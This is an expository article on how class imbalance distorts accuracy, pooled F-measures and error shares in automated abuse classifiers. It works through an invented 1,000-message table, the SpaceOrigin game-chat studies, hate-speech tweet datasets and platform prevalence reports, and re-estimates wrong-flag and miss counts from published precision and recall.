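# Class imbalance and false positives in automated abuse detection

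## How an abuse classifier decides and how its mistakes are counted

Automated abuse detection is the use of programs to find abusive messages on social networks, in comment sections, in game chats and on other online platforms. Human moderators have long read messages and sanctioned people who break a community's rules, but their time is expensive, so platforms also use programs that classify messages as abusive or non-abusive. These programs flag some harmless messages and miss some abusive ones. On most platforms, harmless messages vastly outnumber abusive ones. This class imbalance affects which mistake is more common and how reliable the usual measures of a program's quality are.

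In *Conversation-Based Multimodal Abuse Detection Through Text and Graph Embeddings*, Cécillon, Labatut and Dufour (2025) trained models on messages from players of SpaceOrigin, a French online game. For many of the models, harmless messages labelled abusive made up about 60% of all errors. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how such a model reaches a decision, what counts as an error, and who decided which messages were abusive.

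Definitions of abuse vary. *Tackling Online Abuse*, a survey of the field by Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2019), defines it as any expression meant to denigrate or offend a person or group. Platform operators often define it differently. Almost every community forbids personal attacks and discrimination by race, religion or sexual orientation, according to *Conversational Networks For Automatic Online Moderation* (Papegnies, Labatut and colleagues, 2019), but some also forbid advertising or links to outside sites. A program trained on one community's decisions learns that community's rules, including any unusual ones.

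### From message to flag

A classifier is a program that assigns items to classes. An abuse classifier begins by turning a message into a list of numbers. Sometimes people choose what the numbers measure. For the SpaceOrigin messages, *Impact Of Content Features For Automatic Online Abuse Detection* (Papegnies, Labatut and colleagues, 2017) used the length of the message, the proportion of capital letters, the number of words on a list of insults, and how much the text shrank under compression, since a message full of copied and pasted text compresses well. Newer systems use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model has learned to associate with words. The best text-only classifier in the 2025 study represented each message by 1,024 such numbers. A third approach ignores the wording and describes the surrounding conversation, for example how many people take part and how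 intensely they exchange messages with the author.

Researchers then train a learning algorithm on messages that people have already classified. The SpaceOrigin studies use a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that best separates the two classes while leaving a wide margin on either side. The algorithm gives each new message a score that reflects which side of the boundary the message falls on and how far it is from the boundary. A further calculation can convert that score into an estimated probability that the message is abusive, which is how Cécillon, Labatut and colleagues (2019) describe their scores in *Abusive Language Detection in Online Conversations by Combining Content- and Graph-based Features*.

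To turn scores into decisions, someone has to set a threshold, and the classifier flags every message that scores above it. A message that scores 0.62 gets a flag if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7. Raising the threshold can only remove flags, both wrong and correct ones, so the classifier flags fewer harmless messages but misses more abuse. The best threshold depends on how the flags are used. In their 2017 study of message content, Papegnies and colleagues recommend a higher threshold for a fully automatic system and a lower one for a system that helps moderators find abuse, because moderators can discard the extra wrong flags.

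A platform may respond to a flag by removing the message, queuing it for a person to read, or suspending the sender's account. In *Graph-based Features for Automatic Online Abuse Detection*, Papegnies, Labatut and colleagues (2017) distinguished systems that alert moderators from systems that sanction users automatically, and they thought their own classifier showed more promise in the first role. By lowering its threshold a little, they could catch more of the abuse without adding many wrong flags. Their method also relied partly on the messages that followed the suspicious one, so it could only help moderators deal with an insult after it had appeared in the channel.

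### The outcome table and its measures

Once the threshold is fixed, every message has a true class and a decision, which gives four possible outcomes. The table below shows them for an invented batch of 1,000 messages, 100 of them abusive.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Abusive** | 80 (correct flags) | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| **Non-abusive** | 45 (wrong flags) | 855 (correctly left alone) | 900 |
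| **Total** | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The classifier made 65 mistakes. It flagged 45 non-abusive messages (false positives, or wrong flags) and failed to flag 20 abusive ones (false negatives, or misses). The abusive class is called "positive", as in a medical test, because it is what the system is meant to detect.

Prevalence is the share of all messages that are abusive, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. It is a property of the message stream and does not depend on the classifier. Accuracy is the share of all messages that the classifier labelled correctly. The classifier got 80 abusive and 855 non-abusive messages right, so its accuracy is 935 of 1,000, or 93.5%.

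The false positive rate, miss rate and recall are each calculated within one row of the table, which contains all the messages of one true class. The classifier flagged 45 of the 900 non-abusive messages, a false positive rate of 5%. It failed to flag 20 of the 100 abusive messages, a miss rate of 20%. Recall for the abusive class is the share of abusive messages it flagged, here 80%, so recall and the miss rate always add up to 100%.

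Precision for the abusive class is the share of flagged messages that are abusive. In the first column, that is 80 of 125, or 64%. Precision is easily confused with the false positive rate because both involve the 45 wrong flags. The false positive rate divides those 45 by all the harmless messages, which gives the chance that someone who writes a harmless message will have it flagged. Precision is the figure that matters to a moderator, who works through a queue of flagged messages. In this example, 36% of that queue is harmless.

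The error share is the proportion of all mistakes that are of one kind. Wrong flags are 45 of the 65 mistakes here, an error share of 69%, although the classifier flags only one in twenty harmless messages and misses one in five abusive ones. The 60% that Cécillon and colleagues reported in 2025 is an error share, so it does not mean that their classifiers flagged 60% of harmless messages or that 60% of the flags were wrong.

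Precision and recall tend to pull against each other as the threshold moves, so researchers often combine them in a single number, the F-measure or F1. It is the harmonic mean of the two:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F-measure for the abusive class in the table is 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44, or about 0.71, which papers usually print as 71. Because it is a harmonic mean, it stays close to the smaller of precision and recall. A classifier that flagged a single message, correctly, out of 100 abusive ones would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 1%; the ordinary average of these is just over 50%, but the F-measure is about 2%. The F-measure also equals twice the correct flags divided by the sum of twice the correct flags and all the mistakes, which here is 160 / (160 + 45 + 20). In this formula, a wrong flag and a miss lower the score by the same amount, and the 855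 harmless messages correctly left alone are not counted.

The non-abusive class has its own precision, recall and F-measure, calculated in the same way with the classes swapped, so it helps to check which class a published figure describes. In their 2019 study, Papegnies and colleagues give results for the abusive class only, while the 2025 study reports the macro F-measure, the unweighted average over both classes.

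A classifier that flags messages at random provides a baseline for precision and recall. In their 2017 work on conversation graphs, Papegnies and colleagues replaced the measurements of each message with two random numbers and ran the same algorithm. For the abusive class, recall was 52.6% and precision 29.3%, for an F-measure of 37.6. Precision was close to the share of abuse in the data, 28%, because random flags fall on both classes at the same rate. Their real classifier reached a precision of 76.8% and a recall of 77.2%.

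### The SpaceOrigin dataset

SpaceOrigin is a massively multiplayer browser game whose players negotiate alliances and discuss strategy in French. The researchers had access to 4,029,343 messages. Papegnies and colleagues, who first described the data in 2017, divided these into 3,554,744 chat messages and 474,599 in-game messages that worked more like e-mail. Later papers describe all of them as chat.

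Players reported messages through a tool built into the game, and moderators confirmed 779 of the reported messages as abusive. These messages, written by 226 different people, make up about 0.02% of the log, or one message in roughly 5,200. For the non-abusive class, Papegnies and colleagues drew 2,000 messages at random from those without a confirmed report. They later discarded some messages from both classes because inconsistencies in the database made it impossible to recover the surrounding conversation. That left 655 abusive and 1,890 non-abusive messages, 2,545 in all, the set that Cécillon, Labatut and Dufour used in 2025. The cleaning removed 16% of the abusive class and under 6% of the non-abusive class, though Papegnies and colleagues say that it made no significant difference to their earlier results.

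Abusive messages make up 26% of this dataset, about 1,300 times the share of confirmed abuse in the log. The percentage depends on how many non-abusive messages the researchers chose to sample, which has varied between studies. The first study used two non-abusive messages for each abusive one, and Cécillon and colleagues used equal numbers in 2019. None of these proportions is an estimate of how common abuse is in the game.

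The dataset is also small. To count mistakes fairly, researchers have to test a classifier on messages it was not trained on. In the 2025 study they split the data into ten parts, trained on seven and tested on the other three, and repeated this with different parts. Each test therefore covers about 760 messages, some 200 of them abusive, so each abusive message the classifier misses lowers recall by about half a percentage point.

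Each abusive label required a player to report the message and a moderator to agree, and Cécillon and colleagues reasonably regard this as high-quality annotation. But the player and the moderator were judging the message as part of a conversation. One confirmed message reads "dédicace à Yuuki!", a friendly shout-out that broke the rules only because its author posted it many times in a row. A classifier that uses only the message's text is unlikely to identify it as abuse.

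The non-abusive label is much weaker. It means only that the message has no confirmed report against it, not that anyone read it and found it harmless. The class can contain abuse that no player saw, abuse that players saw but did not report, and messages that a player reported but a moderator let stand. Some abuse seems to have gone unreported. When Papegnies and colleagues read a sample of the conversations, they found that the confirmed message was usually not its author's first suspicious one, though "suspicious" was their own impression and no moderator had ruled on the earlier messages.

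When a classifier catches unreported abuse of this kind, the outcome table records a wrong flag. How much this matters depends on how much abuse players left unreported, which nobody has measured. If only one abusive message in ten led to a confirmed report, a random draw of 1,890 messages would contain about three abusive ones, too few to worry about. If the figure were one in fifty, the draw would contain about 18. That is still under 1% of the class, but a classifier with the recall and false positive rate of the invented table would flag 14 of them, along with 94 of the 1,872 harmless messages. The researchers would count all 108 flags as wrong, although 14 of them, or 13%, would be correct.

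The true effect may be smaller. The 2017 description of the data could mean that the non-abusive messages came only from players with no confirmed report against them, which would have excluded unreported abuse by the 226 known offenders. The later papers instead describe sampling from all messages without a confirmed report.

Having people read and label every message would avoid this problem, and many other datasets are labelled this way, but people can label the same message differently. Mishra and colleagues describe two collections of tweets labelled for racism and sexism that have 2,876 tweets in common. Agreement between the two sets of labels was only 14%, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100% is perfect. Such labelling errors can affect either class. In the SpaceOrigin data, the doubt is mostly about messages labelled non-abusive. A recorded miss is very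 probably a real miss by the moderators' standards, but a recorded wrong flag is sometimes an abusive message that nobody reported.

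## Why accuracy misleads when abuse is rare

The classifier had an accuracy of 93.5% on the invented batch of 1,000 messages. A program that never flagged anything would have had an accuracy of 90%, because 900 of the messages were harmless. The two figures are close, even though the classifier caught four in five abusive messages and the other program would have caught none.

A program that never flags a message has an accuracy equal to the share of messages that are non-abusive, so its accuracy rises as abuse becomes rarer. On the sample that Cécillon and colleagues used in 2025, with 655 abusive and 1,890 non-abusive messages, its accuracy would be 74.3%. On the full SpaceOrigin log, in which moderators confirmed 779 of 4,029,343 messages as abusive, it would be 99.98%. A classifier with 95% accuracy on that log would make about 200,000 more mistakes than the program that never flags anything.

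### The weight of the larger class

Accuracy is a weighted average of how well a classifier does on each class, and the weights are the sizes of the classes:

accuracy = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − false positive rate)

When abuse is rare, accuracy almost entirely measures performance on non-abusive messages. In the 2025 sample, where the prevalence of abuse is 25.7%, raising recall for the abusive class by ten points adds 2.6 points to accuracy, while lowering the false positive rate by ten points adds 7.4. On the full log, the same improvement in recall would catch 78 more abusive messages but add only 0.002 points to accuracy.

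A useful classifier can even be less accurate than the never-flag program, whose only mistakes are the abusive messages it misses. Compared with that program, a classifier makes one fewer mistake for each correct flag and one more for each wrong flag, so it is more accurate only if its precision is above 50%. A classifier with 40% precision would therefore be less accurate, but its queue would still greatly help a moderator who otherwise had to search a log where one message in 5,200 is confirmed abuse.

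This happened in an experiment reported in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained three classifiers to find hateful tweets. Two, an LSTM and a BiLSTM, are neural networks that process text in sequence, and the third uses BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text. The test set included 637 tweets that contained a word from a list of slurs and swear words, and 119 of these were hateful. The counts and accuracies below are calculated from the paper's recall figures.

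| Classifier | Hateful tweets found (of 119) | Harmless tweets flagged (of 518) | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 81.3% |
| LSTM | 37 | 55 | 78.5% |
| BERT | 65 | 88 | 77.7% |
| BiLSTM | 40 | 71 | 76.5% |

Ranking by accuracy puts the program that finds nothing first and the LSTM second, although the LSTM misses more hateful tweets than either of the other trained classifiers. BERT found 28 more hateful tweets than the LSTM but wrongly flagged 33 more tweets. Many moderators would accept that trade, but it lowers accuracy because accuracy counts every mistake equally.

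The other 309 test tweets contained no listed word, and only 15 of them were hateful. BERT's accuracy on the 309 was 92.9%, about 15 points higher than on the tweets with listed words, yet it found just 4 of the 15 hateful ones. Fifteen tweets are too few for a good estimate of recall. Still, judged by accuracy alone, BERT would seem better on tweets that lack obvious hate words, even though it found a much smaller share of the hateful ones.

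### How research datasets come to contain so much abuse

A random draw of 2,545 messages from the SpaceOrigin log would contain, on average, 0.5 confirmed abusive messages. Hate speech on Twitter is less rare, but Rahman and colleagues cite an estimate that it makes up under 3% of posts. At that rate, collecting 1,000 hateful tweets would require labeling more than 33,000 random tweets. Researchers therefore look for abuse where they expect to find it, or keep only some of the harmless messages.

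Researchers most often build datasets by keyword search, collecting posts that contain words from a list of slurs or insults and having people label them. This saves money, but a dataset built only this way misses all abuse that doesn't use the listed words. Rahman and colleagues counted the hateful posts without a known hate word for every 100 that had one. The figure was zero for four earlier datasets and 10.4 for a dataset by Founta and colleagues that combined keywords with random sampling.

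Rahman and colleagues chose tweets for their own dataset using classifiers instead of keywords. They trained five kinds of model on each of five existing datasets, ran the resulting classifiers over a large random collection of tweets, and kept every tweet that at least one classifier scored above a threshold. They then randomly selected tweets from this pool for people to label. About 14% of the labelled tweets were hateful. Among those, 14.6 lacked a known hate word for every 100 that had one. The pool was still limited by what the classifiers could recognise.

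Abuse also becomes more common in a dataset if much of the material comes from known offenders. In a widely used collection by Waseem and Hovy, one person wrote 96% of the racist tweets and another wrote 44% of the sexist ones. A classifier can score well on such data by learning the writing styles of these two people.

The SpaceOrigin researchers kept every usable abusive message and discarded almost all the harmless ones, so that the two classes were the same size. *Graph embeddings for Abusive Language Detection* (Cécillon, Labatut and colleagues, 2021) explains that this was done to avoid biasing the classifier towards the majority class, and that balancing the classes is common in the field and raises performance.

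*ConvAbuse*, by Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021), covers messages that people sent to three chatbots. Alana v2 was an entry in a competition for Amazon's Alexa assistant, ELIZA imitates a psychotherapist, and CarbonBot is designed to sell carbon offsets for flights. For Alana v2 and ELIZA, the researchers grouped conversations by the share of sentences that contained a word from a list, from none to a quarter, and sampled from every group. They labelled all the CarbonBot conversations because there were so few.

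The table compares these datasets. Its ConvAbuse figures are shares of all the annotators' labels, because at least three people judged each message.

| Dataset | Messages | How researchers chose them | Abusive or hateful |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| SpaceOrigin, full log | 4,029,343 | All messages | 0.02% (confirmed) |
| Founta and colleagues, tweets | 91,951 | Keywords and random sampling | 5.0% |
| Davidson and colleagues, tweets | 24,783 | Keywords | 5.8% |
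| ConvAbuse, CarbonBot | 1,515 | All messages | 6.7% |
| Grimminger and Klinger, tweets | 2,999 | Keywords | 11.7% |
| Rahman and colleagues, tweets | 4,999 | Pool chosen by older classifiers | 14.1% |
| ConvAbuse, ELIZA | 2,670 | Sampling by keyword frequency | 21.2% |
| SpaceOrigin, 2025 sample | 2,545 | Harmless messages mostly discarded | 25.7% |
| ConvAbuse, Alana v2 | 2,652 | Sampling by keyword frequency | 27.2% |
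| Waseem and Hovy, tweets | 16,914 | Keywords | 31% |

Sampling does not explain all of these differences. Cercas Curry and colleagues attribute CarbonBot's low share to the lack of keyword sampling, but its users were also talking to a different kind of program. Alana v2, which had a female name and voice, drew more sexual harassment than CarbonBot. Abuse is also not rare everywhere, since about one in fifteen labels for CarbonBot marked abuse even without enrichment.

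How rare abuse is in a dataset also depends on how the abusive class is defined. In the Davidson dataset, 5.8% of tweets count as hateful, but Mishra and colleagues report that annotators judged about another 76% offensive. If the positive class included both groups, harmless tweets would be the minority. Cercas Curry and colleagues list one Twitter dataset in which 89% of tweets are in the positive class, so a program that flagged every tweet would be 89% accurate.

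Some older datasets contain less abuse. Mishra and colleagues report that harassment makes up 0.87% of posts from the gaming site Kongregate, 1.4% from Slashdot and 3.3% from MySpace, in three datasets that researchers labelled in 2009. More recently, HateDay avoided enrichment by randomly sampling tweets from a single day.

### What platforms report

The prevalence figures that large platforms publish are mostly far below 1%. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), violent and graphic content accounted for 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, and adult nudity and sexual activity for 0.07–0.08%. Bullying and harassment are closer to the abuse that chat classifiers look for. Meta put their prevalence on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, up from 0.06–0.07%, according to Briefly's *Meta says online harassment is up and false flags are down*. Meta's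 *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) describes another rise, which came largely from changes in how Meta trained reviewers and organised their work, since these affected how reviewers labelled the samples. YouTube (2021) estimated that videos breaking any of its rules drew 0.16–0.18% of views.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the shares in the datasets. Meta counts views rather than posts, as a company vice president explained in Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram*. A post with a million views counts a million times as much as a post with one, and a post that Meta removes before anyone sees it does not count. The share of abuse among the new posts a classifier screens is therefore probably higher than the published prevalence. For bullying, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* also leaves out cases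 that reviewers could not judge without a deeper understanding of the context, such as remarks that only someone who knows the people involved would recognize as cruel.

Changes in rules and methods also make it difficult to compare figures over time. Meta had relaxed its hate speech policies shortly before the early 2025 figures, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it would start using AI tools to help measure prevalence. The published numbers are good evidence that violations make up a small part of what people see, but they don't reliably show the exact share of abusive messages in any one stream.

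Hateful tweets are likely to be much rarer on Twitter than in the seven Twitter datasets that Zhang and Luo (2018) discussed in *Hate Speech Detection*. Researchers had collected all seven by filtering for keywords or hashtags, and hateful tweets made up between 5.8% and 31.6% of them. Zhang and Luo assumed that this imbalance reflected Twitter as a whole.

### Pooled scores and the hateful class

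Zhang and Luo also pointed out that most studies at the time reported a micro-averaged F-measure. Researchers calculate it by adding up the correct decisions, false positives and false negatives for every class, including the harmless one, and computing a single score from the totals.

When every message has exactly one label, the pooled F-measure equals accuracy, because each mistake counts once as a false positive, for the class the classifier chose, and once as a false negative, for the class the message belongs to. In the invented batch, the pooled totals are 935 correct decisions, 65 false positives and 65 false negatives. The pooled F-measure is therefore 1,870 / (1,870 + 65 + 65), or 93.5%, although the F-measure for the abusive class alone is 71%.

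Few studies gave separate results for each class, but Zhang and Luo found two that did. The best F-measure for sexist messages was 47 points below the pooled score for the whole dataset in one study and 11 points below in the other. Readers who saw only the pooled scores could not have detected either gap.

Zhang and Luo blamed the weaker results on hateful tweets having few words of their own and sharing much of their vocabulary with harmless ones. That may well be right, but a gap of this kind does not prove it, because class imbalance can also produce one. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of each class right, and 100 of 1,000 messages are abusive. It flags 90 abusive messages and 90 harmless ones. Its pooled score is 90%, but its F-measure for the abusive class is only 64%, and this 26-point gap comes entirely from the imbalance. Imbalance could also explain some of the 47-point gap.

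Zhang and Luo compared their classifiers by macro F-measure and reported gains of up to five points over the best earlier method, and up to eight points on hateful content.

Platforms' error figures can hide a weakness in a similar way. Meta reported that in the third quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram. About one in ten of the posts it removed should have stayed up. Both figures describe the same mistakes, but the first is a share of hundreds of billions of posts, nearly all of which Meta left alone. Neither figure includes the violations Meta missed.

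### When accuracy is adequate

Accuracy is simple, and it works well when the classes are equal in size and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. In a balanced test set, a program that never flags anything scores only 50%, and a one-point rise in recall improves accuracy as much as a one-point fall in the false positive rate. Cécillon and colleagues relied on this balance in 2021 when they reported a pooled F-measure, which they called equivalent to the macro F-measure on their data. The two measures can differ even on balanced data, but only slightly unless one kind of mistake is much more common than the other.

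A balanced test measures how well a classifier separates the two classes, but not how many mistakes it will make on a platform. For example, a classifier with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% has an accuracy of 87.5% on a balanced set, and so does one with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 20%. If those rates held on the full SpaceOrigin log, the first classifier's accuracy would be 95% and the second's would be 80%, and the second would make about 600,000 more mistakes. Readers can't tell this from the balanced accuracy unless researchers also publish the two error rates.

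Whether accuracy is a good measure depends more on whether wrong flags and misses do equal harm than on whether the classes are equal in size. If the harms were equal, the best classifier would be the one that made the fewest mistakes, and it could be chosen by its accuracy on a representative sample, however unbalanced the sample. A program that never flags anything could then be the right choice, since a classifier with a precision below 50% would do more harm than good.

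For most uses of abuse detection, it is hard to defend treating false positives and missed abuse as equally serious. When a flag only sends a message to a moderator for review, a false positive may waste a few seconds of the moderator's time, while a missed threat may seriously harm the victim. A false positive is much more serious when the flag automatically suspends an account.

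## Why most mistakes can fall on harmless messages

A classifier can be right about nearly every harmless message and still make most of its mistakes on harmless messages, because there are so many of them. Cécillon and colleagues gave a different explanation for why 60% of the errors in their 2025 study fell on non-abusive messages. They said some of these messages are ambiguous and therefore hard to classify. They did not publish the number of wrong flags and misses for any model, but their published scores are detailed enough to estimate both.

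### Text, graphs and combinations of the two

The methods in the study differ in how they turn a message into numbers, but all of them then use a support vector machine to decide whether to flag it.

Eight of the methods use only the text of the message. One, the baseline, is an older set of 29 hand-chosen measures. The others use five embedding models trained on French text. Word2vec and fastText give a word the same numbers wherever it appears, but fastText also uses fragments of words, so it handles misspellings better. Flair, CamemBERT and FlauBERT take the surrounding words into account. The researchers averaged the numbers for all the words in a message. For CamemBERT and FlauBERT, they also tried a single representation that the model produces for the whole message. The suffix W (word) marks the averaged version, and M (message) marks the whole-message version.

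The graph methods describe the conversation around a message, up to 2,000 messages on either side, rather than the message itself. The researchers turned each conversation into a network of players, 48 on average. Its links record who addressed whom, how intensely, and whether a sentiment-analysis program classified the exchange as positive or negative. They tried 13 existing ways of converting such a network into numbers, two of their own, and a baseline of 477 hand-chosen measures. The better of their own methods, WDA-SG2V, gives each player a label that summarises the links around that player, then treats the labels like the words of a document.

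Finally, they combined pairs of methods in three ways. Early fusion joins the two lists of numbers into one, late fusion passes the scores of two trained classifiers to a third, and hybrid fusion does both.

| Approach | Best method | F-measure |
|---|---|---:|
| Text, hand-chosen measures | Baseline | 75.21 |
| Text, embedding | CamemBERT-W | 81.02 |
| Graph, embedding | WDA-SG2V | 80.61 |
| Graph, hand-chosen measures | Baseline | 83.40 |
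| Text and graph | CamemBERT-W with graph baseline | 87.06 |

The graph baseline beat every graph embedding, but it took almost four hours to compute, compared with seven minutes for WDA-SG2V. Combining text and graphs helped because the two approaches miss different messages. The text classifier caught "Tu dégages de mon salon" ("Get the hell out of my chat"), which the graph classifier missed because the other players did not react. The graph classifier did better with sarcasm and innuendo that provoked a reaction. *Addressing Antisocial Behavior in Multi-Party Dialogs Through Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) also found that combined methods did best on a French dataset of simulated group conversations.

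Cécillon and colleagues made their remark about the 60% while discussing the text methods, and they did not list the models it applied to.

### Error share and error rate

The number of wrong flags is the number of non-abusive messages times the false positive rate, and the number of misses is the number of abusive messages times the miss rate. Dividing one by the other gives:

wrong flags / misses = (non-abusive messages / abusive messages) × (false positive rate / miss rate)

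In the invented batch of 1,000 messages, there were nine harmless messages for each abusive one, and the false positive rate (5%) was a quarter of the miss rate (20%). There were therefore 2.25 times as many wrong flags (45) as misses (20), since nine times a quarter is 2.25.

The share of mistakes that are wrong flags therefore changes with the make-up of the data, even if the classifier's error rates stay the same. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages and misses 20% of abusive ones, wrong flags would be 20% of all mistakes with classes of equal size, 42% in the SpaceOrigin sample, 69% in the invented batch, and 96% if one message in 100 were abusive. The SpaceOrigin researchers chose how many harmless messages to keep, which also affected the share of wrong flags in their sample.

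The final dataset has 1,890 harmless messages and 655 abusive ones, a ratio of 2.89 to 1. A classifier that was equally likely to misjudge either kind would make 74% of its mistakes on harmless messages. For example, labelling each message by coin toss would wrongly flag about 945 harmless messages and miss about 328 abusive ones. Those 945 wrong flags would not be evidence that the messages were ambiguous, because a coin toss doesn't depend on their content.

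Harmless messages made up 74% of all messages but received only 60% of the mistakes. At 60%, there are 1.5 wrong flags for each miss. Dividing 1.5 by 2.89, the number of harmless messages per abusive one, gives a false positive rate of about half the miss rate, so an abusive message was about 1.9 times as likely to be misjudged as a harmless one. For example, a classifier that flagged 10% of the harmless messages and missed 19% of the abusive ones would make 189 wrong flags and 126 misses, so 60% of its mistakes would be wrong flags.

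The difference in class size alone is more than enough to explain why most of the errors fell on harmless messages. Ambiguity could still have caused many of the individual mistakes. If 100 of those 189 wrong flags involved ambiguous messages, a dataset without them would have more misses than wrong flags. But we cannot tell from the error share alone whether they did. If anything, a share of 60% in this sample suggests that the abusive messages were harder to classify.

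### When wrong flags outnumber misses

There is also an exact condition for wrong flags to be the more common mistake, and it does not involve error rates. Every flag is either correct or wrong, and every abusive message is either correctly flagged or missed:

flags = correct flags + wrong flags

abusive messages = correct flags + misses

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the correct flags:

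flags − abusive messages = wrong flags − misses

Wrong flags therefore outnumber misses if and only if the classifier flags more messages than are actually abusive. The invented batch contained 100 abusive messages and the classifier flagged 125, so wrong flags outnumbered misses by 25 (45 to 20).

Precision and recall for the abusive class also show whether the condition holds. Precision divides the number of correct flags by all flags, and recall divides it by all abusive messages, so precision is lower than recall when there are more flags than abusive messages. If precision is 70% and recall is 80%, for example, wrong flags were more common than misses.

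Rahman and colleagues tested three classifiers on tweets with listed hate words, 119 of which were hateful. The LSTM flagged 92 tweets, the BiLSTM 111 and BERT 153. Only BERT flagged more than 119, and only BERT made more wrong flags (88) than misses (54). The LSTM made 55 wrong flags and 82 misses, and the BiLSTM 71 and 79. Harmless tweets were 81% of the test set for all three, so class imbalance did not by itself make wrong flags most of the mistakes, because a classifier can offset it by flagging fewer tweets.

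When abuse is very rare, even a low false positive rate can produce more wrong flags than misses. If a classifier flagged 0.02% of the harmless messages in the full SpaceOrigin log, it would make about 806 wrong flags. Moderators confirmed only 779 messages in the log as abusive, so wrong flags would outnumber misses even if the classifier missed all 779.

### Estimating the mistakes in the 2025 study

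Cécillon and colleagues give the precision and recall behind each of their macro F-measures in an appendix. It is therefore natural to take each figure as an average over the two classes. With *w* for wrong flags and *m* for misses, that gives two equations:

average recall = ½ × [(655 − *m*) / 655 + (1,890 − *w*) / 1,890]

average precision = ½ × [(655 − *m*) / (655 − *m* + *w*) + (1,890 − *w*) / (1,890 − *w* + *m*)]

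The published precision and recall determine the two unknowns, the number of wrong flags and the number of misses. For CamemBERT-M, with a precision of 80.01% and a recall of 81.93%, the solution is about 226 wrong flags and 158 misses. As a check, with those counts the classifier got 75.9% of the abusive messages and 88.0% of the harmless ones right, for an average recall of 82.0%. Its precision is 68.7% for the abusive class and 91.3% for the harmless class, for an average of 80.0%.

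These estimates assume that the average scores apply to all 2,545 messages, although each test covered only some of them. The appendix may instead describe only the abusive class, as the group's 2019 results did. The published F-measures fit either reading, because each is the harmonic mean of the precision and recall beside it, as it would be for a single class or for one way of calculating a macro average. The last column of the table shows the error share if the scores describe only the abusive class.

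| Text method | Precision | Recall | Wrong flags | Misses | Wrong flags as share of errors | Share if scores are for abusive class only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 77.36 | 73.17 | 158 | 297 | 35% | 44% |
| Word2vec | 72.59 | 69.74 | 209 | 324 | 39% | 47% |
| fastText | 75.20 | 76.83 | 276 | 208 | 57% | 52% |
| Flair | 77.16 | 77.50 | 228 | 216 | 51% | 50% |
| CamemBERT-W | 82.69 | 79.41 | 131 | 224 | 37% | 45% |
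| FlauBERT-W | 80.64 | 76.39 | 136 | 262 | 34% | 44% |
| CamemBERT-M | 80.01 | 81.93 | 226 | 158 | 59% | 53% |
| FlauBERT-M | 75.44 | 74.54 | 222 | 257 | 46% | 49% |

Only CamemBERT-M and fastText come close to 60%. If the scores describe the abusive class alone, no text method gets above 53%. Five of the eight have higher precision than recall, which suggests more misses than wrong flags, whether the scores describe the abusive class alone or are averages over both classes. (For averages, this inference holds if the classifier does better than chance and correctly leaves alone more messages than it correctly flags, as all eight do.) This is hard to reconcile with the statement that wrong flags predominate in many models, at least if that statement refers to the text methods.

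The two versions of CamemBERT have almost the same F-measure, 81.02 and 80.96, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between them. Yet they seem to make different mistakes. CamemBERT-M finds about 66 more abusive messages than CamemBERT-W and wrongly flags about 95 more harmless ones. If the scores are for the abusive class only, the difference is smaller, with 134 wrong flags and 118 misses for CamemBERT-M and 109 wrong flags and 135 misses for CamemBERT-W. Under either reading of the scores, most of CamemBERT-M's mistakes are wrong flags and most of CamemBERT-W's are misses. Both versions learned from the same messages, so the ambiguity of those messages can't be the only reason most of a model's mistakes fall on harmless ones.

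Twelve of the 16 graph methods, including WDA-SG2V, also lean towards misses, with precision above recall. The graph baseline is an exception. If its scores are averages, it would misclassify 14% of each class, with about 272 wrong flags and 91 misses. Wrong flags would then be 75% of its errors, almost exactly the share that class size alone predicts.

Combining text with graphs shifts the balance the other way, with recall above precision for 12 of the 15 combinations. The statement about the 60% therefore fits these combinations better than it fits the text methods. But the result for the best combination is uncertain because Cécillon and colleagues report two different pairs of scores for it. The main text gives a precision of 86.21% and a recall of 87.93%, which would mean about 154 wrong flags and 105 misses, so 59% of the mistakes would be wrong flags. The appendix gives 84.41% and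 89.87%, which would mean about 238 wrong flags and 50 misses, or 83%. Both pairs produce an F-measure of about 87.06, so the F-measure can't be used to choose between them.

### The same figure on balanced data

One possible explanation for the poor fit is that the 60% figure predates the 2025 results. The group gave the same figure, in almost the same words, in 2021 for an earlier round of experiments that used the same text methods and in which half of the messages were abusive.

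With classes of equal size, a 60% share implies the opposite, that harmless messages were 1.5 times as likely as abusive ones to be misjudged. Class size cannot explain that difference. If the researchers took the figure from the balanced data, their suggestion about ambiguity is more plausible than it is as an explanation of the 2025 sample. We can only guess whether they did. They may have found a similar share in both rounds, perhaps among models whose separate counts they never published.

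In an older test on balanced data, 58% of the mistakes did fall on harmless messages. Cécillon and colleagues ran this test in 2019, using the 29 text measures on 655 abusive and 655 harmless messages. Precision for the abusive class was 78.59% and recall was 83.61%, which works out at about 149 wrong flags and 107 misses. The classifier flagged 23% of the harmless messages and missed 16% of the abusive ones.

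On the same messages, the graph-based classifier made more misses than wrong flags, unlike the text classifier. Its precision of 90.21% and recall of 87.63% correspond to about 81 misses and 62 wrong flags. All three combinations of text and graph measures also made more misses than wrong flags. One possible explanation is that some harmless messages were worded like abuse, which would not affect a classifier that ignores wording. Another is that the text classifier flagged messages more readily in general. The published scores are not enough to distinguish between the two.

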